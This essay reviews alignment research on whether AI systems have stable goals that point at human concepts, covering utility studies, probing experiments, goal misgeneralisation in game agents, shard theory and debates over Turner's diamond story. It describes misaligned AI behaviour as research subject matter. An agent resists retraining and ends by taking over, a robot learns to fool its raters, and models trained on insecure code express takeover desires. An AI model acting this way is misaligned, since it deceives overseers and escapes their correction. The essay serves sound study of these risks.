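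*Utility Engineering* found that utilities were stable when researchers reworded or translated the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. They asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task at all. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio between their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another.

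The ratios between utilities matter because an agent that maximises expected utility weighs utilities against probabilities. If it values one outcome twice as much as another in a news article and five times as much in a school essay, it will accept different risks in each. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. With no writing task, it did so for none. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the preferences change or the model is predicting what its user expects. In either case, a utility function measured in one context poorly predicts fine trade-offs in another.

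### Preferences that don't motivate

People who want something usually work harder to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They first measured the preferences of seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. If an entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing which reward was attached to each.

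Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, their entries won 76.8% of comparisons, which shows that the models had room to improve and the judges could tell good work from bad. Offering to fund something harmful made the work worse, so the models did respond to the description of the prize.

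This result may show less than it seems to, because a model might treat the sponsor as part of the exercise, and a person who didn't believe in a prize wouldn't work for it either. But the experiment shows that a ranking can predict choices very well without influencing anything else. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for decisions in games. The paper fits preferences to models' answers to direct questions and uses them to predict decisions in the final round, where there is nothing left to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would take for themselves.

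### Reading preferences and changing them

Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. The probes did little better than chance on a model with one billion parameters, but on one with 70 billion they predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This is good evidence that larger models encode something like the ranking, though it doesn't show that they use it.

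In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) let two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to carry out, using a pool of 6,000 tasks, and fitted utilities to the choices. A probe of the models' internal activity then predicted the utilities of new tasks, with a correlation of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A probe that used another network's summary of each task's wording did worse, so the models' activity contained information beyond each task's topic.

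The same task can be attractive to one persona and not to another. A persona is a character that a language model can simulate, including the helpful assistant that users normally talk to. When Gemma was acting as the assistant, the probe scored harmless tasks an average of 4.52 points higher than harmful ones. When the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher. The probe based on wording alone still scored harmless tasks higher. The state that Gilg and colleagues found therefore seems to track how good a task is for the current persona.

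The researchers changed this state to see whether it affects choices. A probe measures activity along one direction, which is a particular pattern across the network's units. They added a little of this pattern to Gemma's activity where it was reading one task and subtracted the same amount where it was reading the other. The probability that Gemma chose a given task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which task they boosted. Random patterns of the same strength had no effect.

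The same methods produced no comparable effect on Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences more accurately. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a smaller model handling conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 when the researchers used it to steer the model, whereas an average of four other probes reached 0.530. The internal state that is easiest to read may reflect a model's choices rather than cause them.

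The experiment shows that this pattern can control Gemma's choice between two tasks, but other things may normally control it too. Gilg and colleagues found several unrelated directions that predicted preferences, and they don't claim that theirs is unique. Their direction also separated true statements from false ones, so it may represent approval in some broad sense instead of utility. Because every option was a piece of text, the results don't show whether Gemma prefers a kind of task or features of the text that usually go with it.

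### Coins, walls and cheese

Researchers can separate a goal from its usual signs more easily in a simple game, where they control everything the network sees. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to new situations but the goal its designers intended does not.

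Attributing a goal to a system needs some justification, and Langosco and colleagues offer a test. They compare the explanation that the system is an agent pursuing some reward with the explanation that it is a device following a fixed rule. If its behaviour is more probable under the first, they count it as goal-directed. In a small grid world, a system that reliably went to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of 0.07. The test is close to Dennett's view written as a calculation, and it supports only the claim that a system behaves as if it had a utility function.

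The two parts of the CoinRun agent learned different things. The actor chooses the moves. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation, and training uses these estimates to improve the actor. The critic looks more like a utility function, since it gives every situation a number. Its estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. The actor reached the wall in 114 cases and kept moving right in all of them, whereas an actor that shared the critic's goal should have stopped there.

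The actor's goal-like property was a tendency to move right, and the critic's was a tendency to assign high value to the end wall. Both the rightward direction and the wall had coincided with the coin in training. The critic's value estimates were easy to read, but the actor's behaviour did not follow them.

Other researchers found the same failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins, only slightly more than the 55.50% that a baseline agent picked up along the way. More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. This works because the designers knew which cue to separate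 from the coin, whereas they would have to guess which cues go with another person's happiness.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these agents, which had been trained with the cheese always in the top right corner region. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on the distances between the agent, the cheese and the corner were right in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after accounting for the length of the path, so being near the cheese seems to have triggered the pursuit of it.

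About halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 channels, each a rough map of the maze. In 11 of them, activity peaked where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. They could also redirect the agent by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers that make up the 128 channels. The agent then often walked to the corresponding place in the maze.

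This is causal evidence of a kind that CoinRun lacked, but the control was partial. The edited agent sometimes ignored the false cheese, as the unedited one sometimes ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked only slightly better than editing one, and actually moving the cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must have been tracking it too. The maze network therefore had at least two goals, one tied to the cheese and one to the cue that had accompanied it in training. The researchers found duplicate markers of the cheese's location, but no sign of a single number for how good reaching it would be.

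### Plans in a box-pushing game

In CoinRun and the maze, the agent could do well by heading toward a target. Sokoban takes more foresight, because the player has to push boxes onto marked squares and can get a box permanently stuck in a corner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned to play Sokoban without being given a model of the game or a planning method.

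Researchers trained probes to predict the direction from which an agent would next step onto each square of the board, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The probes were far more accurate when given the agent's internal activity than when given the board alone. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes improved when the researchers made the agent wait for a few steps before its first move, which suggests that the agent was working them out.

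Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited the agent's activity to mark the short route as one it would never take and to direct it towards the start of the long one. When the routes were for the agent's own walk, it solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. When the routes were for a box, it did so in 56% to 81%. Random edits succeeded in at most about a third of cases. The agent therefore acted on the plan it encoded.

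Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. Certain channels hold future moves, and the connections between them encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a world model. The network extends a path forwards from each box and backwards from each target. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which lets another path form.

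Here the goal-like thing is a plan that starts from the boxes and targets and consists of many local pieces. It refers to the targets themselves, whose positions vary between levels, so no fixed corner could stand in for them during training. But unlike Ana's father's loneliness, which has no identifying mark, a target in Sokoban is just a marked square, so an agent only has to recognise the mark to identify it.

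A plan isn't a utility function either, because it encodes what the agent is going to do, whereas a utility function would also rank the outcomes the agent has decided against. Bush and colleagues saw the agent drop poor routes for better ones, so it must compare them somehow, but neither study isolated an internal state that assigns a value to each possible outcome.

### Which of the claims has support?

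There is good evidence that language models' choices fit a utility function when the outcomes are very different and the context stays the same. The fit is much worse for finer comparisons. There is also good evidence that larger models encode preferences in a form that probes can read. The evidence that these encoded preferences cause choices is much narrower. It comes mainly from one model choosing between pairs of tasks, and the same method failed on another model. The game-playing networks provide clearer cases of cause and effect, but researchers edited a location or a plan in those networks.

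None of these studies has found a single state that ranks outcomes and guides behaviour in every context, as an explicit agent's utility function would. Carrying a language model's values over to a new world model would first require choosing which persona and which context to take them from. The maze network goes for the cheese when it is close and otherwise often for the corner. It looks more like a collection of learned habits, which is how shard theory describes values in general, than an agent with one utility function.

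## If values are learned habits of choice, does the pointers problem disappear?

If all values are learned habits like those of the maze network, there may be no utility function to translate. A habit triggered by a concept is already connected to it inside the same network, so nobody has to define the concept or find its counterpart in a second model. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed this view of values in 2022, and Turner used it to describe how someone might train an AI to care about diamonds.

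### Shard theory

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes human values as influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and are active in some contexts. Turner and Pope call these influences shards. Suppose someone tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend. Similar thoughts then become more likely in similar situations, and eventually the person has a friendship shard.

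A shard can begin as a reflex and become more elaborate. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* (2024) retells Turner and Pope's example of a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab a juice pouch, then to move around looking for one, and then to model where one might be. By then the shard uses a latent variable, the location of a pouch the baby can't see. But the baby still has no rule that scores whole worlds by how much juice they contain.

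Turner and Pope's best argument is based on how people come to care about each other. A genome cannot contain a pointer to the concept of another person's happiness, because each brain learns that concept and stores it in a location that can't be predicted from the genome. Yet most people care about other people, and they still care after learning that people consist of cells. So a fairly crude reward system must be able to attach values to learned latent variables without anyone defining them first.

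One reader objected that political attitudes are partly heritable, so genes must encode some biases. Turner replied that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, although the genome probably doesn't store any mathematics. Genes could instead affect how well certain brain regions learn. This is a fair answer, but it means evolution may have tuned the learning process in ways that engineers don't know how to copy.

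Pope wants to copy as much of the process as possible. In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Pope compared two ways of reproducing a painting. A photograph captures the colours more exactly than a human copyist could, but it misses the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint. If you don't know which features matter, it is safer to repeat the process that produced the original. Pope argues that people don't know which features of their own values matter. The analogy works only if training a network is enough like growing up. Pope's evidence is that brains and language models both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, with a smaller amount of learning from reward.

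### Turner's diamond story

Turner's story is in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). Like the MIRI researchers, he chose diamonds to avoid arguments about what people value. The story ends with the AI killing everyone and taking over the world. Turner counts this as a success because he only wants to show that the AI could end up caring about diamonds instead of something that merely correlated with them in training. He expects many of the details to be wrong.

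Turner's agent makes a great many diamonds but also cares about other things, unlike the diamond maximiser in Arbital's entry. In a note he added in December 2022, Turner writes that an agent which settles on maximising one familiar quantity seems "extremely hard and anti-natural".

In Turner's story, a network is first pretrained to predict a large amount of varied data, then learns to control a robot by imitating people. The data contain more about diamonds than usual, including recordings of people who walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner expects the network to form roughly the human concept of a diamond, which it will do if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right.

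The trainers then reward the robot for going near diamonds. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make the rewarded actions more likely. Since the network already represents the presence of a diamond, a small adjustment can link "there is a diamond nearby" to "move towards it". Turner expects training to strengthen this link early, because it is a simple function of the network's existing representations.

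The same rewards could also teach the robot to approach gems, or shiny objects, or objects in general. The trainers therefore replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs, a white shiny object or some other small object, and penalise the robot for approaching. They might also put a written label under the real diamonds to make the network's diamond concept more active. Turner imagines between 50 and 1,000 of these trials. He wants them early, before the robot knows it is in training, because after that it could avoid the sapphire only to stop the trainers from changing its goals.

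Next, the agent has to become more capable without losing its diamond concept. It plays chess and solves increasingly hard mazes, and each success brings it to a diamond and a reward. The trainers also offer it gambles, penalizing it for taking two certain diamonds and rewarding it for taking an even chance of five, which averages 2.5 diamonds. Meanwhile, the network keeps learning to predict its surroundings and develops more advanced concepts, some of them alien to people. These could replace the diamond concept in guiding the agent's choices, but Turner thinks this is unlikely because the diamond concept already leads the agent to its rewards. Each reward strengthens the link between that concept and the agent's choices, leaving less room for another concept to improve them.

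Finally, the agent becomes reflective. It learns to predict its own decisions, and then how further training would alter them. An agent that wants diamonds can see that a successor without this desire would make fewer of them, so it tries to protect the desire. It might test each change on a copy of itself and go back to a saved version if its values shift. By now it also has shards for power, games, reward and human approval, and these sometimes work against each other. For example, the agent might stop to look at a nearby diamond and miss the chance to acquire a hundred distant ones. It removes such conflicts by settling on a single utility function in which diamonds dominate.

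The story therefore ends with something close to an explicit agent, except that the agent wrote the utility function itself instead of getting it from a programmer. Because the agent wrote it in its own concepts, nobody ever had to translate it from one ontology to another.

### Caring about diamonds without defining them

Arbital's diamond maximiser needed a rule for whether carbon-14 counts as carbon when identifying diamonds. Turner thinks his agent would not need one, because its diamond concept can be more or less active, and the agent tries harder to approach an object when the concept is more active. Typical diamonds activate the concept more than doubtful ones do, so the agent would steer towards futures full of typical diamonds. Turner points out that people become fond of diamonds in the same way, without first deciding how pure a diamond has to be.

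A critic of a related essay by Turner describes a case where the boundary would matter, in which an AI with a fleet of diamond factories discovers a process that saves energy but adds impurities. At that scale even a 0.001% saving is enormous, so the AI has good reason to work out how impure a diamond can be. One of Turner's defenders replies that an agent that wants diamonds would be careful. It might look for a less doubtful saving first, or commit to a purity limit before changing anything. That seems plausible, but the agent can set the limit only by consulting its own concept of a diamond. If the trainers would have drawn the line elsewhere, the agent's reasoning would not reveal it.

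Turner contrasts his approach with designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and another, the evaluator, predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. If training makes the first part aim only for high scores, it will search for plans that the evaluator overrates. This is the same problem as the photograph in front of the camera, but with plans instead of pictures. Turner objects to making a high score the AI's goal, but not to people judging its behaviour in order to reward it during training.

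Turner imagines two children. One wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, and the other wants to work hard. Only the first has a reason to fool his mother. The second still compares plans and may sometimes overrate one, but he isn't looking for plans that he will overrate. Turner makes the same point about a person who likes spending time with friends. They could search for whatever plan their mind would most overrate as time with friends, but they would expect to end up daydreaming alone, so the search doesn't appeal to them.

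Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, asked how this differs from thinking hard about what to do. Someone who considers enough plans will come across some that look much better than they are, whether or not they want to. Others pointed out that people fall for cults and strange ideologies after considering far fewer plans than a superintelligence would. Turner agrees that there is some risk but expects a reflective agent to keep it small. He seems right that an agent is safer without a motive to deceive itself. But the comparison assumes that training has produced the second child, and his critics mostly doubt that it would.

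### Soares's objections

Soares published a reply in October 2022, and Turner answered him in the comments. Soares first argued that the training wouldn't produce much intelligence. If every task is about diamonds, it will produce a simple robot that heads for diamonds. If the trainers add tasks that require thought, the rewards will also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that his tasks already require thought, since they include chess and difficult mazes, and that he doesn't mind if the agent comes to value understanding the world. This is a good answer for someone who isn't trying to build a maximiser, though every additional goal will compete with diamonds when the agent has to choose between its goals.

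Soares also expected the agent to value things that merely accompany diamonds in training, such as glittering objects, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds rather than there being more of them. Turner asked why the agent would learn these goals in place of the diamond goal rather than alongside it. He counts this among his main worries but thinks fairly simple changes to training could deal with it.

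Wentworth objected that hardly anything in the story rewards the agent for causing more diamonds to exist, and that an agent that wants diamonds near it might even come to dislike the ones far away. He would reward increases in the total amount. Turner agreed that trainers could add such rewards, but he expected the agent to start making diamonds without them. He compared this to his own wish to see a swarm of solar collectors around a star, although nobody has ever rewarded him for building one.

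Soares's third objection concerns how values change when people reflect on them. Many human values operate only in narrow circumstances. Most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand people one after another, yet people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant strangers or less about the people in front of them, and small differences in how they think it through could determine which they choose. The strength of a desire doesn't determine whether it survives reflection either. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, but eventually keep the unease and lose the enjoyment.

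Turner answers that an agent that decides mainly by counting diamonds will reject any settlement it expects to yield fewer diamonds. He thinks the desire to mock loses because it directly conflicts with other strong values, such as empathy. Pursuing diamonds and pursuing power both take resources, but an agent can divide its resources between them. He grants that reflection is sensitive to details and that the subject needs more serious work, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

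Another commenter suggested that some shards have an advantage from the start. A drive to investigate or to gain power would already be part of the agent's planning when it first reflects. The desire for diamonds might be more like a craving for ice cream, which a person notices and plans around but doesn't regard as one of their deepest values. Turner's answer doesn't fully deal with this, because it shows that an agent whose planning serves diamonds would protect that goal, while the commenter doubts that the agent's planning would serve diamonds at all.

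Soares added that MIRI had a different purpose in posing the diamond problem, which was to learn how to aim a mind at a chosen target. He thought a recipe for training and hoping would teach the researchers little, even if it worked. Turner replied that "use deep learning" was excellent advice for anyone building a vision system, even without an explanation of how the finished system would recognise objects. The comparison is limited because engineers can test a vision system on new images and throw it away if it fails, whereas a capable agent with the wrong values may first reveal them in a situation where nobody can correct it.

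### Two cues that agree in training

Wentworth considered a different flaw fatal. Turner's contrast cases work only if the trainers label them correctly, and people make systematic mistakes. In a well-known experiment, people watched a robot through a camera and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Trainers who reward a robot for approaching a convincing fake diamond would likewise strengthen its tendency to seek things that look like diamonds. The network may well already have a concept that covers both real diamonds and good imitations, because they have a lot in common, including their use in jewellery.

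A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose the robot's tendency to approach an object is

a · D + b · G

where D is 1 if the network's diamond concept is active, G is 1 if the object glitters, and training sets the weights a and b. The training objects are real diamonds, which should score 1, and chairs, which should score 0. Diamonds have both cues and chairs have neither, so any weights that add up to 1 fit every case perfectly. Now the robot meets a piece of cut glass, which glitters but isn't a diamond. Its score is b, about which the training cases say nothing.

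The answer depends on how the network learns. If both weights start at zero and grow at the same rate, each ends up at 0.5, and the glass attracts the robot half as strongly as a diamond does. But if pretraining has made the diamond concept twice as active as the glitter cue, D is 2 for a diamond. A standard learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the activity of its cue, which gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. A diamond still scores 1, but the glass scores only 0.2. This is why Turner cares so much about pretraining, and why a written label under the diamonds might help.

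Contrast cases help more. If the trainers add pieces of glass and always penalise the robot for approaching them, only a = 1 and b = 0 will fit (with D back at 1). But if glass fools the trainers every time, the best fit is a = 0 and b = 1, and the robot cares only about glitter. In between, much depends on whether the network blends the two cues or picks a winner. Suppose the trainers show the robot ten pieces of glass and some of them fool the trainers. A network that blends the cues gives glitter a weight equal to the share of mistakes. A network that picks a winner might behave like a Bayesian who starts with equal confidence in "approach diamonds" and "approach glitter" and expects each rule to match the rewards 90% of the time:

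| Pieces of glass that fool the trainers | Weight on glitter if the network blends the cues | Probability of "approach glitter" if it picks a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.1 | less than 0.001 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.9 | more than 0.999 |

Turner expected the desired value to weaken smoothly as the trainers make more mistakes, roughly as in the middle column. Wentworth expected the better-fitting rule to gain weight exponentially, as in the last column. He worried about a third rule, "approach whatever these trainers take for a diamond", which matches all ten rewards, so the last column is less reassuring than it looks when mistakes are rare. After one mistake, this third rule would be nine times as probable as "approach diamonds", and after four mistakes it would be more than 6,000 times as probable.

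Pope replied that networks rarely learn what produces their rewards, just as people don't discover their own reward circuitry by noticing what they enjoy. Networks often memorise exceptions to a simple rule instead of learning a more complicated one. Turner added that the robot would have no concept of the labelling process so early in training. Wentworth answered that it wouldn't need one, because if the trainers' mistakes follow a simple pattern, such as always accepting glass with a certain cut, the network only has to learn the pattern.

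Pope then suggested that the agent would acquire many overlapping shards, each based on a slightly different concept of a diamond. The agent might prefer polished stones to large rough slabs because its trainers did. Turner found this encouraging, since having more shards makes it more likely that some are aimed at the right thing. Wentworth did not, because the same mistaken rewards would have shaped all the shards, and one plan could exploit all their errors.

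The order in which an agent learns things may also matter. One commenter described an agent that comes to care about diamonds first and only later notices that its trainers make mistakes. It would avoid exploiting those mistakes because the resulting rewards would change its values. Wentworth thought that steering one's own training this way was an advanced skill, and that the agent would notice the trainers' mistakes long before acquiring it. Others replied that the agent would mostly just need to keep pursuing diamonds. Nobody in the exchange had measurements to settle this, though several of these claims could be tested on small networks.

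The question of reference remains even when nobody has to define "diamond" or translate a utility function. It becomes the question of which of the network's concepts training attaches behaviour to. The trainers have to find cases in which the right concept and its rivals would lead to different behaviour, and they have to know the right answer in those cases. With diamonds they can ask a jeweller, and in CoinRun the researchers could see where the coin was. If the aim is for an AI to care whether Ana's father is lonely, the trainers need examples in which he sounds cheerful but is lonely, labelled by somebody who knows. Wentworth's original difficulty was that nobody observes such things directly, and the same difficulty now makes the examples hard to label.

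### When the agent learns what it is

Turner ends *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* with five open questions, the last about ontological shift. An AI may at first believe that it is a robot with a body in one place, then discover that it is a program running on many servers. Turner asks whether its desire to be near diamonds would still work. Its concept of a diamond could survive the discovery intact, but the desire also relies on a concept of where the agent is, and a program spread over many servers isn't clearly near anything.

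Turner expects more thought to resolve this question, with help from answers to the other four. Kokotajlo considered it one of the two hardest on the list. The other was how the diamond shard would keep other shards from removing it.

Another commenter said the story is in effect a claim about ontological shifts. The agent starts with a reflex to walk towards visible diamonds and ends up making long-range plans about diamonds anywhere in its world model, and its target is supposed to stay the same. This requires early learning to keep influencing later learning. The commenter suspected that the influence fades in very large networks, because each update changes them only slightly and they may keep every hypothesis that fits the data instead of building on the first one that worked. It also seemed "too good to be true" to the commenter that the quirks of training are exactly what alignment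 needs. Turner answered that seeming too good to be true isn't a reason for the idea to fail, and that some people seem to have values with the same helpful properties.

### The theory since 2022

Kokotajlo also pointed out that shard theory describes simple reflexes at the start and sophisticated shards that bargain with each other at the end, but explains little about how the reflexes develop into those shards. Turner agreed that this gap was substantial. A later reviewer complained that most of the theory's true claims had already appeared in work on predictive processing, which treats the brain as a prediction machine, and that the new claims were often confused.

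Turner still defends the theory. He supervised the project on the maze network and has since described his team's experiments as strong evidence that networks learn a blend of goals that different situations activate. The experiments support that claim for a small network. But one of the maze network's goals was a corner that had only been associated with the cheese, so the result fits Soares's second objection just as well.

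Soares has not become more optimistic. In 2025, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that developers who train an AI don't get to choose what it ends up wanting. Some of the optimists have moved away from shard theory. One commenter who returned to Turner's story after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 was hopeful for other reasons, mainly that values seem easier to learn than people had feared and that training data shape them more than the learning algorithm does.

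The language-model experiments by Trhlik and colleagues and by Gilg and colleagues broadly fit shard theory, since the models' preferences varied with context and persona. But these studies examined finished models, and Turner's account depends on what happens during training, when a concept that guides a simple habit must keep that role as the network becomes far more capable.

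## Does a model that understands human words solve the pointers problem?

Turner's trainers need many carefully chosen trials to get a robot to pursue diamonds, but someone using a language model can type the word "diamond". The model has learned how people use the word, so the designer doesn't have to define it or find the right variable inside the network. In 2023, alignment researchers began to argue about how much of the older problem this had solved.

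### Barnett's argument

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates the older worry. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to be farther from its centre. The wish-granting device does this by hurling her out. You wanted her alive and unhurt, but you specified only distance, and a complete wish would have to contain every judgement you would make about the result. Soares argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would likewise act as programmed, and that the program might match people's intentions badly.

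Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, argued that GPT-4 should make people who held this view more optimistic. He accepted that MIRI's researchers had always expected an advanced AI to understand human values. But a system that understands them might lie or say nothing, so his argument was about a function that people can use, which takes an outcome and returns a judgement of how good it is. He thought GPT-4 was close to providing one, because it distinguished good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person and usually did what users meant. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

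On this account, an assistant can fail you because your instructions may not capture what you want, or because it may not be trying to follow them. Barnett cites a 2017 talk in which Soares used the example of the cartoon broom that floods a room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. Soares blamed the flood on Mickey's objective, which left out other things Mickey cared about. This is a failure of the first kind. In a restatement a year later, Barnett added that people around 2015 expected a general AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal rigidly and literally, and that language models mostly don't behave like this.

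### Predicting approval and wanting what people want

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the difficulty was getting something as complicated as human values into an AI's preferences, when nobody had a reliable way to put anything there. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if you could build one but were not the main obstacle. In 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay was about the complexity of what an AI would need to want.

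Others questioned what a usable judge of outcomes would achieve. One sceptic pointed out that a very short program could phone a stranger and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this solves alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model built into an AI could follow the AI's whole train of thought. But the model's answers would help only if the AI acted on them.

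Soares instead doubted that ordinary people could directly name a goal that would stay good when a superintelligence pursued it as hard as it could, so he considered matching their answers to moral dilemmas too low a standard. He preferred to point an AI at what careful people would conclude after long reflection. A language model's imitation of that reflection might contain small errors that grew into large ones. Another reader thought Barnett used "human values" to mean what people say when asked, while MIRI used it to mean what they would want if they knew more and thought longer.

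One of MIRI's defenders argued that preferences are harder to instil than knowledge because reality corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. An AI that reasons badly about chemistry will probably reason badly about economics too, and will fail at both, whereas an AI that doesn't care about people can excel at both. A critic replied that training can penalise bad behaviour just as it penalises bad predictions. This is true where the trainers can recognise the behaviour as bad, but Turner's trainers could not when cut glass fooled them.

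A better world model reduces the information needed to single out any concept in it, but this may not make training more likely to produce the intended goal. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that a goal needing k bits to specify has a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. If the intended goal needs 20 bits and "do whatever raters approve of" needs 15, the wrong goal has 32 times the weight. If a better world model cuts these to 10 bits and 5, the wrong goal still has 32 times the weight. The intended goal gains ground only if the gap between them shrinks, and good moral judgement in a chatbot is no evidence of that.

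Barnett seems right that language models have removed one old difficulty, since designers no longer need to write out everything they care about. But his value function has a limitation that got little attention in the dispute. Its input is a description, which somebody or something has to write. If the description left out Wentworth's unreported genocide, a language model would misjudge that world just as the people who saw only pictures of it did. To prevent that, the system that plans the actions would have to put what it knows into words without losing anything that matters, which again means translating between a world model and human concepts.

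### What words settle

The pointers problem has three parts for a trained system. The network must have a concept that corresponds to what people care about, someone must be able to pick out that concept, and the concept must govern what the system does.

Learning from text gives a network a good chance of having the concept, because continuing a story requires keeping track of what the characters want and what they hide. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example of a story completed by a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI, that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David writes a lukewarm reference. Novels, letters and diaries also contain many people who sound cheerful but are lonely, and the narrator or writer reports both. These are the kind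 of labelled cases that Turner's trainers would need for Ana's father, although the labels are only as good as the writers' insight into other people.

Some philosophers deny that this amounts to having concepts. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that language models learn the form of language rather than its meaning, and that readers project meaning onto the output. But LaCroix also says that a functional grasp of language might be enough for some alignment problems. Coding assistants that search a program for what they need to carry out a request seem to have at least that. Even if a network does have concepts, they may match ours for electrons but not for ideas that depend on having a human mind. A system that never experiences effort might have no counterpart to our idea of "easy to understand", even if it uses the phrase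 correctly.

Language helps most with picking out the concept. LaCroix compares an AI and its user to an employee and an employer, and argues that such arrangements can go wrong even when both want the same thing. Suppose one player thinks of a number from one to ten, and both win a prize if the other guesses it. Without communication, they win only one time in ten. If the first player can say the number, they win every time. LaCroix concludes that language is necessary for robust alignment but not sufficient.

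A word selects a concept only as precisely as people have used the word. If nobody has ever had to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as a diamond, the word "diamond" won't settle it. A word also selects the network's version of the concept. For example, the network's concept for "lonely" may be closer to "what people would call lonely" than to "lonely". The two agree in nearly every sentence ever written, but differ when everyone involved is mistaken about whether someone is lonely.

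Understanding words helps least with the third part, because an instruction is just another input to the policy, and training determines how the policy responds to it. This does not explain why training on a limited number of conversations should make a concept such as honesty influence behaviour in situations those conversations never covered.

### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, offer an answer called the persona selection model. A network first learns to predict text, which teaches it to simulate the people, fictional characters and AIs in that text. Developers then give it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and the network continues the Assistant's part. Even a few sample dialogues in the prompt can produce a rudimentary assistant. Further training makes the Assistant's replies more helpful, accurate and harmless. According to the persona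 selection model, this training mostly selects and refines a character the network could already simulate. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is older, but they named it and assembled the evidence.

On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. One can write the idea as Bayes' rule:

P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) · P(character)

Suppose the network starts out 99% confident that the Assistant is a competent, honest programmer and 1% confident that it is a saboteur. The honest programmer leaves a security hole in one program out of 100, and the saboteur in one out of two. After one insecure program, the honest programmer is still about twice as probable as the saboteur. After two, the saboteur is 25 times as probable. As the saboteur becomes more probable, so do all its other traits.

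Something like this seems to happen. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues also discuss a less sinister case, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

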